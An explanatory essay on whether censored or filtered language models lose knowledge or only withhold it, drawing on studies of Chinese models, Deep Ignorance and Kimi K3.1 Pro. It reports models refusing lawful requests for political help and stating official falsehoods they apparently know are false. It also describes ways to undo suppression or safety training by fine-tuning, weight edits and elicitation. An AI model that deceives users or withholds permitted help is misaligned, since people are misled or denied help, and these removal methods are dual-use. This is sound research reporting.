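Text should be easier to filter by date than by topic, since most publications carry a date. Several teams have trained models only on text from before a certain year, often to study the past or to test forecasts of events too recent to appear in the training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several of these projects, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

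Later text still gets in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces one leak to publication records. The date for a book is the year of printing, but the date for a journal may be the year the series began. An issue from 1950 could therefore pass the filter if the journal first appeared in 1890. The filter worked as designed, and no classifier was at fault. The researchers add that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked in. These would be harder to detect, because someone would have to draw particular answers out of the model and judge them.

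Filtered knowledge can also enter a model during post-training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats a text as seen if it appears in either the pretraining data or the example conversations that teach a model to follow instructions. The researchers kept only conversations that a person could have written with knowledge from before 2000. They also excluded subjects that existed earlier but became important only after 1999.

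A Chinese company could filter the crackdown out of its pretraining data and then accidentally put it back by fine-tuning the model on conversations copied from a foreign chatbot. *Deep Ignorance* did not test for this kind of leak, because O'Brien and colleagues did not turn their models into chatbots.

Historical models also show that a low test score can understate what a model has learned. *A Language Model from 1913* reports results on 5,362 modern test questions, selected because they cover fairly timeless activities such as cooking, animal care and fishing. The model's score still depended strongly on how closely the language of the questions matched the style of its training text. A filtered model may likewise fail a question because the wording is unfamiliar, even though it has learned the fact.

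### Working out a missing fact from hints

Even a perfect filter leaves behind text that implies what it removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such hints. They gave five real cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. These other places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not infer the answer from a nearby city. The researchers also added small errors to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real ones.

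None of the examples identified the cities, but when the researchers asked for a city's real name, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use this knowledge in a multiple-choice question about the local food, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57% when the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries. The models did this without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the cities during training.

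Each hint can be weak. In another task, models learned to predict the flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' probabilities usually indicated the right coin.

However, the test was much easier than recovering a censored event would be. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model trained without the Tiananmen crackdown would have to infer the event itself from mentions of vigils, embargoes and sudden dismissals. Treutlein and colleagues also supplied thousands of consistent examples about each city, whereas in ordinary training data the hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Even with these advantages, the models were unreliable. They could not define some of the more complicated mathematical functions they had learned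 to calculate, and they did poorly when the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety.

That conclusion is from 2024, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The tests also prevented the models from reasoning in writing, which current models do at length. A model that cannot make an inference in a single step might still make it by writing several pages of reasoning.

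No one seems to have run a comparable test on a strong model with one topic filtered out of its pretraining data. The historical models could provide a much harder test. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions the "Einstein test", which would check whether a model that has read only earlier physics can arrive at Einstein's theory of relativity. A single later textbook in the training data could supply the answer and ruin the result.

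### Reading the missing facts in the prompt

Users can also give the model the information that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. For each abstract, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question that an expert could answer from memory. A non-expert was meant to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers then asked their models each question twice, once alone (the "closed-book" test) and once with the abstract (the "open-book" test).

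The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract, which the models could learn from other sciences.

O'Brien and colleagues could block this route with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to give the correct answer even when the prompt contained it. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the filtered subject and put the abstract in its prompt.

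The test provides little evidence about difficult work, because each question needed only one fact from one short passage. Someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous has to choose between methods, notice what a paper leaves out and work out why an experiment failed. But people can now give models much more than an abstract. Maier notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks.

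O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may add little danger, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is less true of political censorship, because a user in China may be unable to open a foreign news site that a chat service can still search.

### Hacking and general programming skill

Some abilities survive filtering because the model can learn them from material the developer wants to keep. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent example. According to Maier's summary of the company's announcement, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. The company traced this to security material in the general data from a late stage of training and in its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both but kept the ordinary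 programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run commands the model chose. Constantin reports scores of 81% with the cuts, 90.5% without them and 33% for Kimi K3. By these scores, the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They look more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Because the uncut version scored so close to 100%, the test may also understate the difference on harder tasks.

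An independent test confirms that much ability remains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

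Finding a flaw in source code requires knowing how programs use memory and what happens when they receive unexpected input. Programmers need the same knowledge to fix bugs, so an AI developer who wants a good coding assistant can't filter it out. Moonshot's test also supplied most of the specific facts, including the code and the hint, so it mainly measured skill.

Moonshot started from K3's base and cut security material only from later training stages, so a model trained from scratch without that material might do considerably worse. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that could do more than the best closed ones, and it did not try to make the model harmless.

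### Telling missing knowledge from recoverable ability

Filtering should work best on details that nothing else in the training data implies. On 18 May 1989, for example, the student leader Wu'er Kaixi wore hospital pyjamas to a televised meeting with China's premier, Li Peng. A model that had never read about the meeting could not deduce what he wore, however well it reasoned, but it might deduce that the army had used force in Beijing that June, because many later events point to it. It could also write a competent essay against martial law without knowing about the events of 1989.

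Researchers could separate these cases by giving a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same questions, with increasing amounts of help.

| What both models receive | What it means if the filtered model now does as well as the other |
|---|---|
| The question alone, with no written reasoning | The filter leaked, or the model worked out the answer during training |
| The question and room to reason in writing | The model can deduce the answer from other knowledge |
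| The question and the missing documents | The model lacked only the facts |

If the filtered model still did worse with the documents in its prompt, it would lack some skill in using them as well as knowledge of their contents. *Deep Ignorance* did not find this deeper deficit.

To tell a leak from an inference, the researchers would need to test for both arbitrary details and conclusions that a model could deduce. If a filtered model mentioned the pyjamas, its training data must have mentioned them too, but if it stated only that soldiers had fired on civilians, it might have deduced that. The researchers could also plant a known number of documents about an invented event in the data before filtering, then count how many got through and find out how few a model needs to learn the story.

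## Whether a censored model has lost the facts or withholds them

Outsiders cannot run such paired tests on Chinese models, because the companies publish neither their training data nor an uncensored version of each model. Researchers have to infer from a model's answers whether it never learned about the 1989 crackdown or learned about it but withholds the facts. Chinese models are still a useful natural experiment, because researchers know roughly which subjects the government censors and can put the same questions to foreign models whose developers did not have to follow Chinese censorship rules.

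### How nine models answered 145 questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025), and five came from OpenAI and Meta. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

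Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of a correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, averaged over the settings tested.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate share of the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
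| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The calculation assumes that the published inaccuracy rates are shares of all responses, including refusals, as the figures in the study's supplement suggest. Meta's two Llama models refused less than 3% of the time, but Pan and Xu did not score their accuracy because the models sometimes replied in English.

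The Chinese models varied widely. The think tank CEIAS summarises their refusal rates as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. In the supplement, Pan and Xu write that Chinese models were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but their regression supports this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. They also found that Chinese models gave shorter answers even when they did not refuse. That evidence is weaker, because most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, which wrote about twice as much as any other model.

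The completely inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, such as one that found no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an account of internet censorship that mentioned only lawful management and a clean online space. The rest were made up. One Chinese model, which Pan and Xu do not name, described Liu Xiaobo as "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology", even though the question had introduced him as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

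Probably no one trained a model to give that answer, since a censor would want a refusal or an account of Liu as a convicted criminal. The model probably confabulated, either because it had never learned who Liu was or because its training had steered it away from the true answer without supplying another. Pan and Xu acknowledge that inaccurate answers can come from sparse knowledge as well as from censorship.

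### Comparing languages with countries of origin

Decades of censorship have left big gaps in Chinese-language text, so a model could lack facts even if its developer didn't censor it. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in English too. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the language of the question should affect refusals more than the origin of the model. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but for each model the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

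Two other comparisons point to deliberate training. The Chinese models refused far less often on the thirty questions about less sensitive subjects, such as the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They refused most often on ethnic issues and democratic movements, including Tiananmen, and least often on Chinese leaders and policies, where approved accounts are easy to find. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, although Pan and Xu think its academic origins may explain the difference.

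This is good evidence about refusals but weaker evidence about wrong answers, because Pan and Xu compared the two languages only on refusals. Filtering a subject out of the training data in both languages would also produce a model that did badly in both. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship.

Language can matter much more than it did in their sample. In *Europe, we have a problem*, the commentator Tristan Mendès France (2026) reports on tests of models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of 10 in French and English. Mistral does not have to satisfy Chinese regulators in Europe, so the likelier cause is the model's training data, which may include Chinese state media or text written by Chinese models. A false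 answer in Chinese therefore does not by itself show that a developer meant to censor. It also does not show that Mistral Medium has lost the facts, since the same weights produce a different answer in French.

### Models that recognise their own false answers

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for more direct evidence that models know what they deny. They ran two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models (32 billion and 8 billion weights) without any external filter.

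A language model wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The larger Qwen model answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers and used 90 of them for the main test. To build a reference list of facts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had a Google model check them. The list contains more than 1,500 facts. Those for a question about how people in China commemorate 4 June include candles and the image of Tank Man.

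The Qwen models usually gave false answers to these questions. One typical answer described the Chinese government as always committed to protecting Uyghur culture. But the models occasionally answered correctly and mentioned facts from the reference list. A model is unlikely to guess a specific fact, so even a rare correct answer is good evidence that the fact is in its weights.

Casademunt and colleagues then tried various ways of obtaining truthful answers without giving the models any information about the censored subjects. Most of them helped. In ten attempts at each question, the smaller model produced 26% of the reference facts originally and 73% with the most effective method. The extra facts must have come from its weights. The best methods also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1, but none eliminated false answers.

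The Qwen models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model directly to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The researchers also used statements on unrelated subjects to train a simple classifier on the models' inner layers, and it distinguished true answers from false ones fairly well.

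These signs suggest that the models assert the official account without believing it. They state it when asked, but tend to reject it when they judge it as someone else's text, and a signal in their inner layers marks it as false. However, a model might pass these tests partly by recognising the style of official statements, so passing them is weaker evidence that it knows a particular fact than a correct answer is.

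The study cannot show how often Qwen gives false answers, because the researchers chose questions for low accuracy. They also favoured questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over ones the model always refused. This tilted the selection towards subjects the model knew something about, so the results do not show what share of censored facts the models have kept. Some of the remaining 27% may be missing from the smaller model, as expected for its size even without censorship.

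### A model whose facts and suppression were hard to separate

If training has only hidden the facts, it should be possible to recover them intact. Greg Frank, chief scientist of MACE AI, tried this on four models in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026). Frank found the internal activity that distinguished politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and cancelled it while the model wrote.

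Three of the models then gave 17 accurate answers out of 32, compared with 15 before, and none described the wrong event. Frank concludes that these models answer correctly once the censorship is gone. But they gained only two accurate answers, and there was little suppression to remove, because the models already answered almost half the questions accurately and one of them was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

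Qwen3-8B reacted very differently. It stopped refusing, but 39% of its 96 answers described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Another 20% had the wrong date, and only one answer was accurate. (Frank's text says that 72% of the answers had the wrong event or date, but the published breakdown supports 59%. The higher figure seems to include answers that lost the subject entirely.)

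Frank thinks the same internal activity in this model marks a question as sensitive and carries some of the facts about it. That would make the suppression difficult to remove without damaging the knowledge. Alternatively, the intervention may have been too strong. The 96 answers came from tests at several strengths, the highest of which made the model less coherent, and 19% of the answers were garbled. In either case, a model that confabulates after someone alters it may have had the facts before. Casademunt and colleagues got many true answers from other Qwen3 models with gentler methods.

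### Why counting refusals understates censorship

Refusal rates alone can understate censorship. In Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek refused much less often than BaiChuan, but about a third of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. Users are less likely to notice a false answer than a refusal.

Frank argues that Alibaba's models have moved from refusing to answer to steering the narrative. Each model answered the same 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (Party talking points that deny established facts).

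| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All these models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. An auditor who counted only refusals would find nothing wrong with the two newest models.

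Frank describes the change as a fall in refusals from 25% to zero, but that is a difference of four questions, and the oldest model had refused only one. The study itself shows that small sets of questions can mislead. In a test with eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones, but with 32 questions the difference was 9 points. The steering scores are also uncertain because they come from a single automated judge. On another set of answers, Gemini classified 43 as evasive, and a human reader agreed about only 14 of them. Frank was the sole author, and nobody seems to have repeated the work.

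The human ratings in the same study are firmer evidence. Readers classified 32 answers in Chinese from each of four models. Qwen2.5-7B refused no questions, but readers rated 94% of its answers as propaganda and found factual errors in 22%. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% of the questions and answered 88% accurately. Ranking the two models by refusals would therefore wrongly suggest that Qwen2.5-7B is less censored.

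Newer Chinese models still refuse some questions. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Otherwise the six models repeated official positions, evaded the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so the move towards steering may be specific to Qwen.

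Official Chinese positions also appeared in answers on other subjects. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to the internet. CEIAS had earlier found similar language in Chinese models' answers about human rights and surveillance. A benchmark limited to questions about China would not detect such answers.

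Aleph Alpha sells AI systems to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Its own system also graded the answers. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reached a more mixed conclusion two weeks later after asking hundreds of questions in several languages. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that some Chinese models readily criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered that it does and that the violations are extensively documented. Yet when Mendès France tested a GLM model that Mistral offers, 64% of its answers in Chinese and 47% in English were propaganda or refusals. Results from one version of a model, or one set of questions, may not hold for another.

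### Refusing to help with political activity

Models can also withhold practical help, and in these cases ignorance is easier to rule out. In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues asked ten models to assist with lawful, peaceful political activity (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). They wrote each request in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, declined to explain how to organise a petition in Chinese cities and recommended official channels, but it clearly had the knowledge, because it explained how to organise one in a Canadian city.

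The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise other people more often (60%) than requests to express an opinion (33%). They refused even pro-government mobilisation requests more often (54%) than requests to criticise the government without organising anyone (42%). This resembles the censorship of Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might mobilise people.

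Some of these refusals were stricter than the models' own classifications of the requests would suggest. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones as involving no mobilisation.

The models refused requests about China less often in Chinese than in English, but they often deflected instead, for example by adding heavy qualifications or referring the user to an official body. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Someone who tested these models in English and counted refusals would miss most of these deflections.

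The American models in the study also refused 23% of requests about China and none about other places, so some caution about China does not depend on Chinese rules. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the Chinese models' extra refusals were specific to politics overall. They also counted blocks by the companies' platforms as refusals, and cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the models' weights.

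### Telling lost facts from withheld ones

Since a single refusal or false answer seldom settles the matter, researchers have to look for the same fact in several ways.

| What researchers observe | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model gives the fact in another language, or in some runs but not others | The weights hold the fact, and something usually keeps it out of the answer |
| Specific details appear after a change that supplied no information about the subject | The weights hold those details |
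| The model rejects its own false answer when it thinks another model wrote it | It probably knows better, but may only recognise official language |
| The inner layers respond differently to sensitive and ordinary questions | The model recognises the subject, and may know little else about it |
| Nothing brings the fact out | The fact may be missing, or the methods may be too weak |

The fourth observation is easy to overrate. Frank trained readouts that perfectly separated sensitive questions from others in every model, but they did equally well on food and technology, and even on questions with random labels. The readouts still did well on political subjects they had not been trained on, including for Microsoft's model. A model can therefore represent a subject as politically sensitive in China even if its developer never trained it to censor anything.

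Some of the reference facts are easier to guess than others. A model might suggest candles for 4 June without having read about the vigils, but it would be unlikely to guess that there was a statue called the Goddess of Democracy. Trying the same methods on a model known to have no knowledge of the subject would show how many of the reference facts can be guessed.

The clearest test would compare a chat model with its base model. If the base model completes sentences about the crackdown accurately but the chat model's answers deny that it happened, post-training caused the difference. If neither can supply the facts, the gap probably arose in pretraining. This test works only if the developer has released both versions, and a base model may need some prompting before it produces facts it has learned.

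The same approach could settle why the model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Researchers could repeat the question many times, ask it in English, and ask who helped to write Charter 08, the democratic manifesto for which Liu went to prison, without naming Liu. If the model sometimes gave the correct biography, it had the facts, and the false answer was a by-product of suppressing them. If it invented a different career each time and could not connect Liu with the manifesto in either language, it had probably never learned who Liu was.

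## Whether later fine-tuning undoes the suppression

If a model learned the facts about the Tiananmen crackdown and post-training only taught it to withhold them, a little more training should bring them out, but a model that never learned them has to be taught them. Companies have repeatedly got Chinese models to give withheld answers, and safety researchers have measured how much text it takes to teach a model what was filtered out of its training data.

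### Why post-training leaves knowledge in place

DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If it then used 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each to teach the model to avoid political subjects, the pretraining text would be 370,000 times as long as those examples. Such a small set can still change how the model behaves, because "give the official position when a question sounds politically sensitive" is a simple rule that covers thousands of questions. But training changes the weights mainly when the model makes errors, so once the model reliably gives the approved answers, the examples have little further effect. They also never require it to predict an account of the crackdown, so they do little to change whatever weights store one.

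*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) explains this fragility through data compression. The better a model predicts a token, the fewer bits it takes to store that token. A token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model is therefore like compressing its training text, and most of the reduction in size comes from the largest body of text, the pretraining data. Later training toward different behavior should disturb what the model learned from a few post-training examples long before it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining.

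On this theory, pushing a model back towards its pretrained behaviour is easier than pushing it away. Ji and colleagues tested this on three of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and three sets of examples. In every combination, training a model back towards its earlier behaviour produced a lower loss than training it forward. This evidence is indirect, because the loss does not measure how many examples a reversal would take.

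The theory also predicts a "rebound", in which a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that Ji and colleagues found this pattern: models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when the team then trained them on bad ones. If political suppression works the same way, a censor can't make it last just by adding more approved answers to the training. Neither study tested this on political facts.

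The 2026 study also found that fine-tuning examples undo a model's alignment most when they differ greatly from what the aligned model would have written. Whether a company accidentally loosens a Chinese model's censorship may therefore depend on which examples it uses as well as how many.

Suppression also seems to be strongest in the languages that matter most to the censor. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes tests from May 2025 by SpeechMap, a public research project. Qwen3's open-weight models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and inconsistently in Finnish. Alibaba may have used few or no Finnish examples when it trained the models to avoid these subjects.

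### Partisan knowledge in a neutral model

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined what post-training changes inside a model by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version Meta made from it. Tam had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. The new study gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science.

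The base model often took a side. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat model described the policy neutrally. Along the partisan direction, the base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the chat model's only 0.40. Tam also broke the internal activity into thousands of components and identified five that corresponded to recognisable partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the five were active in the base model for some sentences, but none were active in the chat model for any sentence.

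Tam then strengthened two of the five components while the models generated text. With the anti-Biden component strengthened, the base model's output called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat model's output still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training disconnects partisan structure from the model's output without removing it.

The best evidence that the structure survives is that the chat model's internal activity still separates the two parties' tweets. Given one tweet from each party, Tam's readout ranks the Republican one as more Republican about 93% of the time. The equal shift that Tam notes in both models' partisan scores was inevitable, because the scores measure the activity that Tam was strengthening. In the earlier work, strengthening the whole partisan direction did make the chat model reverse its stance on some issues, so fine-tuning weakened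 the direction's connection to the model's output but did not remove it.

Tam did not retrain the chat model, so the study does not show how much fine-tuning would make it partisan again. Meta also trained the model to present several views, which is different from training it to deny an event. Still, Tam cites similar results for toxic language and safety training, including research showing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This fits how DeepSeek's R1 responds to censored prompts, where it skips its usual reasoning and gives a stock reply.

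### Companies that removed the restrictions

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776 in February 2025. Perplexity says its experts identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and that it trained the model on answers to about 40,000 prompts in several languages. Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which it trained on about 350,000 examples in many languages about subjects where R1 showed bias, plus 110,000 examples of safe behaviour. Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about 2.2 times as many as R1, which implies that R1 had responded to about 45%. It also found that R1 1776 did about as well as MAI-DS-R1, so Perplexity's much smaller set of examples seems to have been enough.

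| Release | What the company did | Sensitive prompts unanswered or censored before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 (Perplexity, February 2025) | Trained R1 on about 40,000 prompts | About 55% | About 1% |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft, April 2025) | Trained R1 on about 460,000 examples | About 55% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic AI, October 2026) | Edited selected weights | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Hirundo, October 2026) | Trained the model to drop the behaviour | 46.6% | 4.0% |

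The table's percentages come from different tests. Microsoft ran the test for both R1 models, while Interpretic AI and Hirundo each tested their own release. Hirundo used 500 questions it wrote itself and counted biased answers and propaganda as well as censorship.

Perplexity's retraining did little harm to the model's other abilities. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that R1 1776 and the original differed by a few tenths of a percent on most tests. The exception was AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%.

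Interpretic AI's release is different because the company describes its method as a "targeted weight edit" and mentions no training examples. It has published no paper or code, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it changed. If the result holds up, someone can remove most of a model's political censorship without teaching it anything about politics, which would be good evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Interpretic AI tested the political questions only in Chinese, and cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. For example, Frank's attempt to cancel the censorship in an earlier Qwen model produced many answers about the wrong event.

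Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) makes a similar claim about two other Chinese models. The company says it found and removed the weights responsible for the restrictions, while keeping the models' reasoning ability and their refusals of harmful requests. If so, a company could remove political suppression from a finished model without undoing its ordinary safety training.

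All these companies had a commercial reason to report success. Perplexity and Microsoft wanted to offer their customers a popular Chinese model without its political drawbacks, Hirundo sells model repairs, and Multiverse Computing sells modified models. Microsoft's result for R1 1776 is more persuasive than the others because it reflects well on a competitor's model.

### Restrictions that came back or stayed

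Training a model to answer censored questions can be as superficial as training it to refuse them. In 2025 Can Rager and colleagues studied a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's R1 1776. They found no censorship until they ran the model with rounded weights, as many people do to save memory. It then refused some questions in line with Chinese government positions. Rounding involves no new training, so Perplexity's training must have hidden some refusals without removing them.

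Slanted answers may also be harder to remove than refusals. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested products built on Chinese models. Its *Guided Intelligence* reports that the products' developers consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion through what people read as well as by blocking content.

MPF's finding is compatible with the companies' figures, because a model can respond to 99% of sensitive questions and still give the Party's version in many of its answers. The finding also fits the compression theory. Later training can override refusals learned in post-training, but it moves the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. If the pretraining text included a lot of state media, the model may keep repeating it.

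Hirundo found that a political difference can also appear when a model writes code rather than answers questions. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, changing only the client named in the instructions. Attackers could exploit 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese one. In Hirundo's modified model, this gap and two others were no longer statistically significant, but a significant gap between the American contractor and a neutral client remained in another comparison. Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gaps on purpose. It tested one model on one task, chosen because the gap was clearest there.

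Some developers want to give the model different political values instead of just removing the censorship. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company post-trained "to reinforce Western values", then tested on 803 prompts in seven categories. The company argues that leading AI companies share similar worldviews and that open-weight models let others choose a different one. A state could use the same freedom to add its own slant to an American model. Nous Research has published its training data and test, so others can at least check what it taught the model.

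### Retraining the *Deep Ignorance* models

Filtering is harder for an attacker to undo, because further training has to supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on the 24,453 scientific papers they had used to define the forbidden subject. They did four runs for each model, adjusting all the weights in two and training a small set of added weights in the other two. Each run went through the papers twice, taking about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,300 books of 100,000 words.

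After fine-tuning, the filtered models scored higher on hazardous biology but remained below the unfiltered model's original scores. Unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the processing of a chosen subject, recovered much sooner under the same fine-tuning.

The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Almost any change to the weights may uncover knowledge that a suppressed model still has, but a filtered model cannot learn virology from articles that don't contain it. A company that wanted its restrictions to survive ordinary fine-tuning by customers would therefore have good reason to prefer filtering to suppression.

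Filtering was not the best defence in every test. In one attack, the researchers directly altered the models' internal activity, using 32 practice questions to find the most effective change. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test but not in the completion test. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models better tactics for multiple-choice questions, since it is very unlikely to have taught them biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack but only slightly more resistant to retraining, if at all.

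O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect collecting good training text on a dangerous subject to be harder, since it may require money and expert help.

That obstacle would barely exist for the 1989 crackdown. Outside mainland China, anyone can download encyclopedia articles, memoirs and declassified diplomatic reports about it. The facts are also fewer and less technical than the contents of 24,453 biology papers. Even if a filtered model relearned both subjects at the same rate per page of new text, knowledge of the crackdown would probably be much easier to restore.

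### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi developed a method called DETER to make filtering more durable. It uses some of the removed documents as examples of what the model should not learn. Their medical models had 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

After the filter had removed the most medical web pages, the model trained on the rest in the ordinary way. But after every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

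ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss on the kept text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + *c* × η × (slope of the loss on the medical text)

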